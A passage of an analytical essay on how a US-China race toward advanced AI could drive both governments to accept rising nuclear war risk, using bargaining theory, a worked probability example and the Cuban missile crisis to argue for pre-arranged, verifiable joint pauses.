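People also feel their own stakes more vividly than an opponent's. An American official knows what he fears from Chinese AI, but thinks Beijing would lose little by giving up its program, since it would be no worse off than before. A Chinese official could think the same about an American pause, so each would expect the other to give way first.

The same news may also make both sides willing to accept more nuclear risk. News of an AI model that designs its successors would make the laggard fear permanent defeat and the leader think victory was close. Each government would then be least willing to yield when it thought the other had the most reason to.

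Suppose two rival governments would each accept a 50 percent risk of nuclear war, but each thinks the other will stop at 10 percent. One moves bombers, creating a 15 percent chance of war, and expects the other to give in. Instead, the other puts its missiles on alert, creating another 15 percent chance of war. If neither yields, the chance that war has broken out after three such steps is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 percent. At each step, the governments consider only the risk still ahead, because they have already survived the earlier ones, so the total risk could pass 50 percent without either deciding to accept that much. If each had known that the other would also accept 50 percent, neither would have expected a 15 percent risk to make the other give in, and both would have had a reason to bargain before the first step.

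Fearon's other main explanation for war is that governments have private information about their resolve and a reason to exaggerate it. Any government can claim to care more than its rival, so rivals discount the claim. Alerts and troop movements are more convincing, partly because they are dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the greatest source of instability, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Transparency about what each model can do would help governments judge the stakes, but a faster race would leave them less time to correct mistakes about each other's limits, and Brundage thinks racing itself encourages dangerous shortcuts.

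Governments can also arrange to lose less by backing down. In 1962 Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which gave Khrushchev something in return for taking his out of Cuba. If China and the United States could each pause a dangerous project at a loss of 15 instead of 50, perhaps by stopping together and letting inspectors check, neither should accept more than a 15 percent risk of nuclear war to avoid pausing. Kennedy and Khrushchev were bargaining over missiles that both could count, but nobody has yet agreed how to count AI, so the two countries would need to work out such an arrangement before a crisis.
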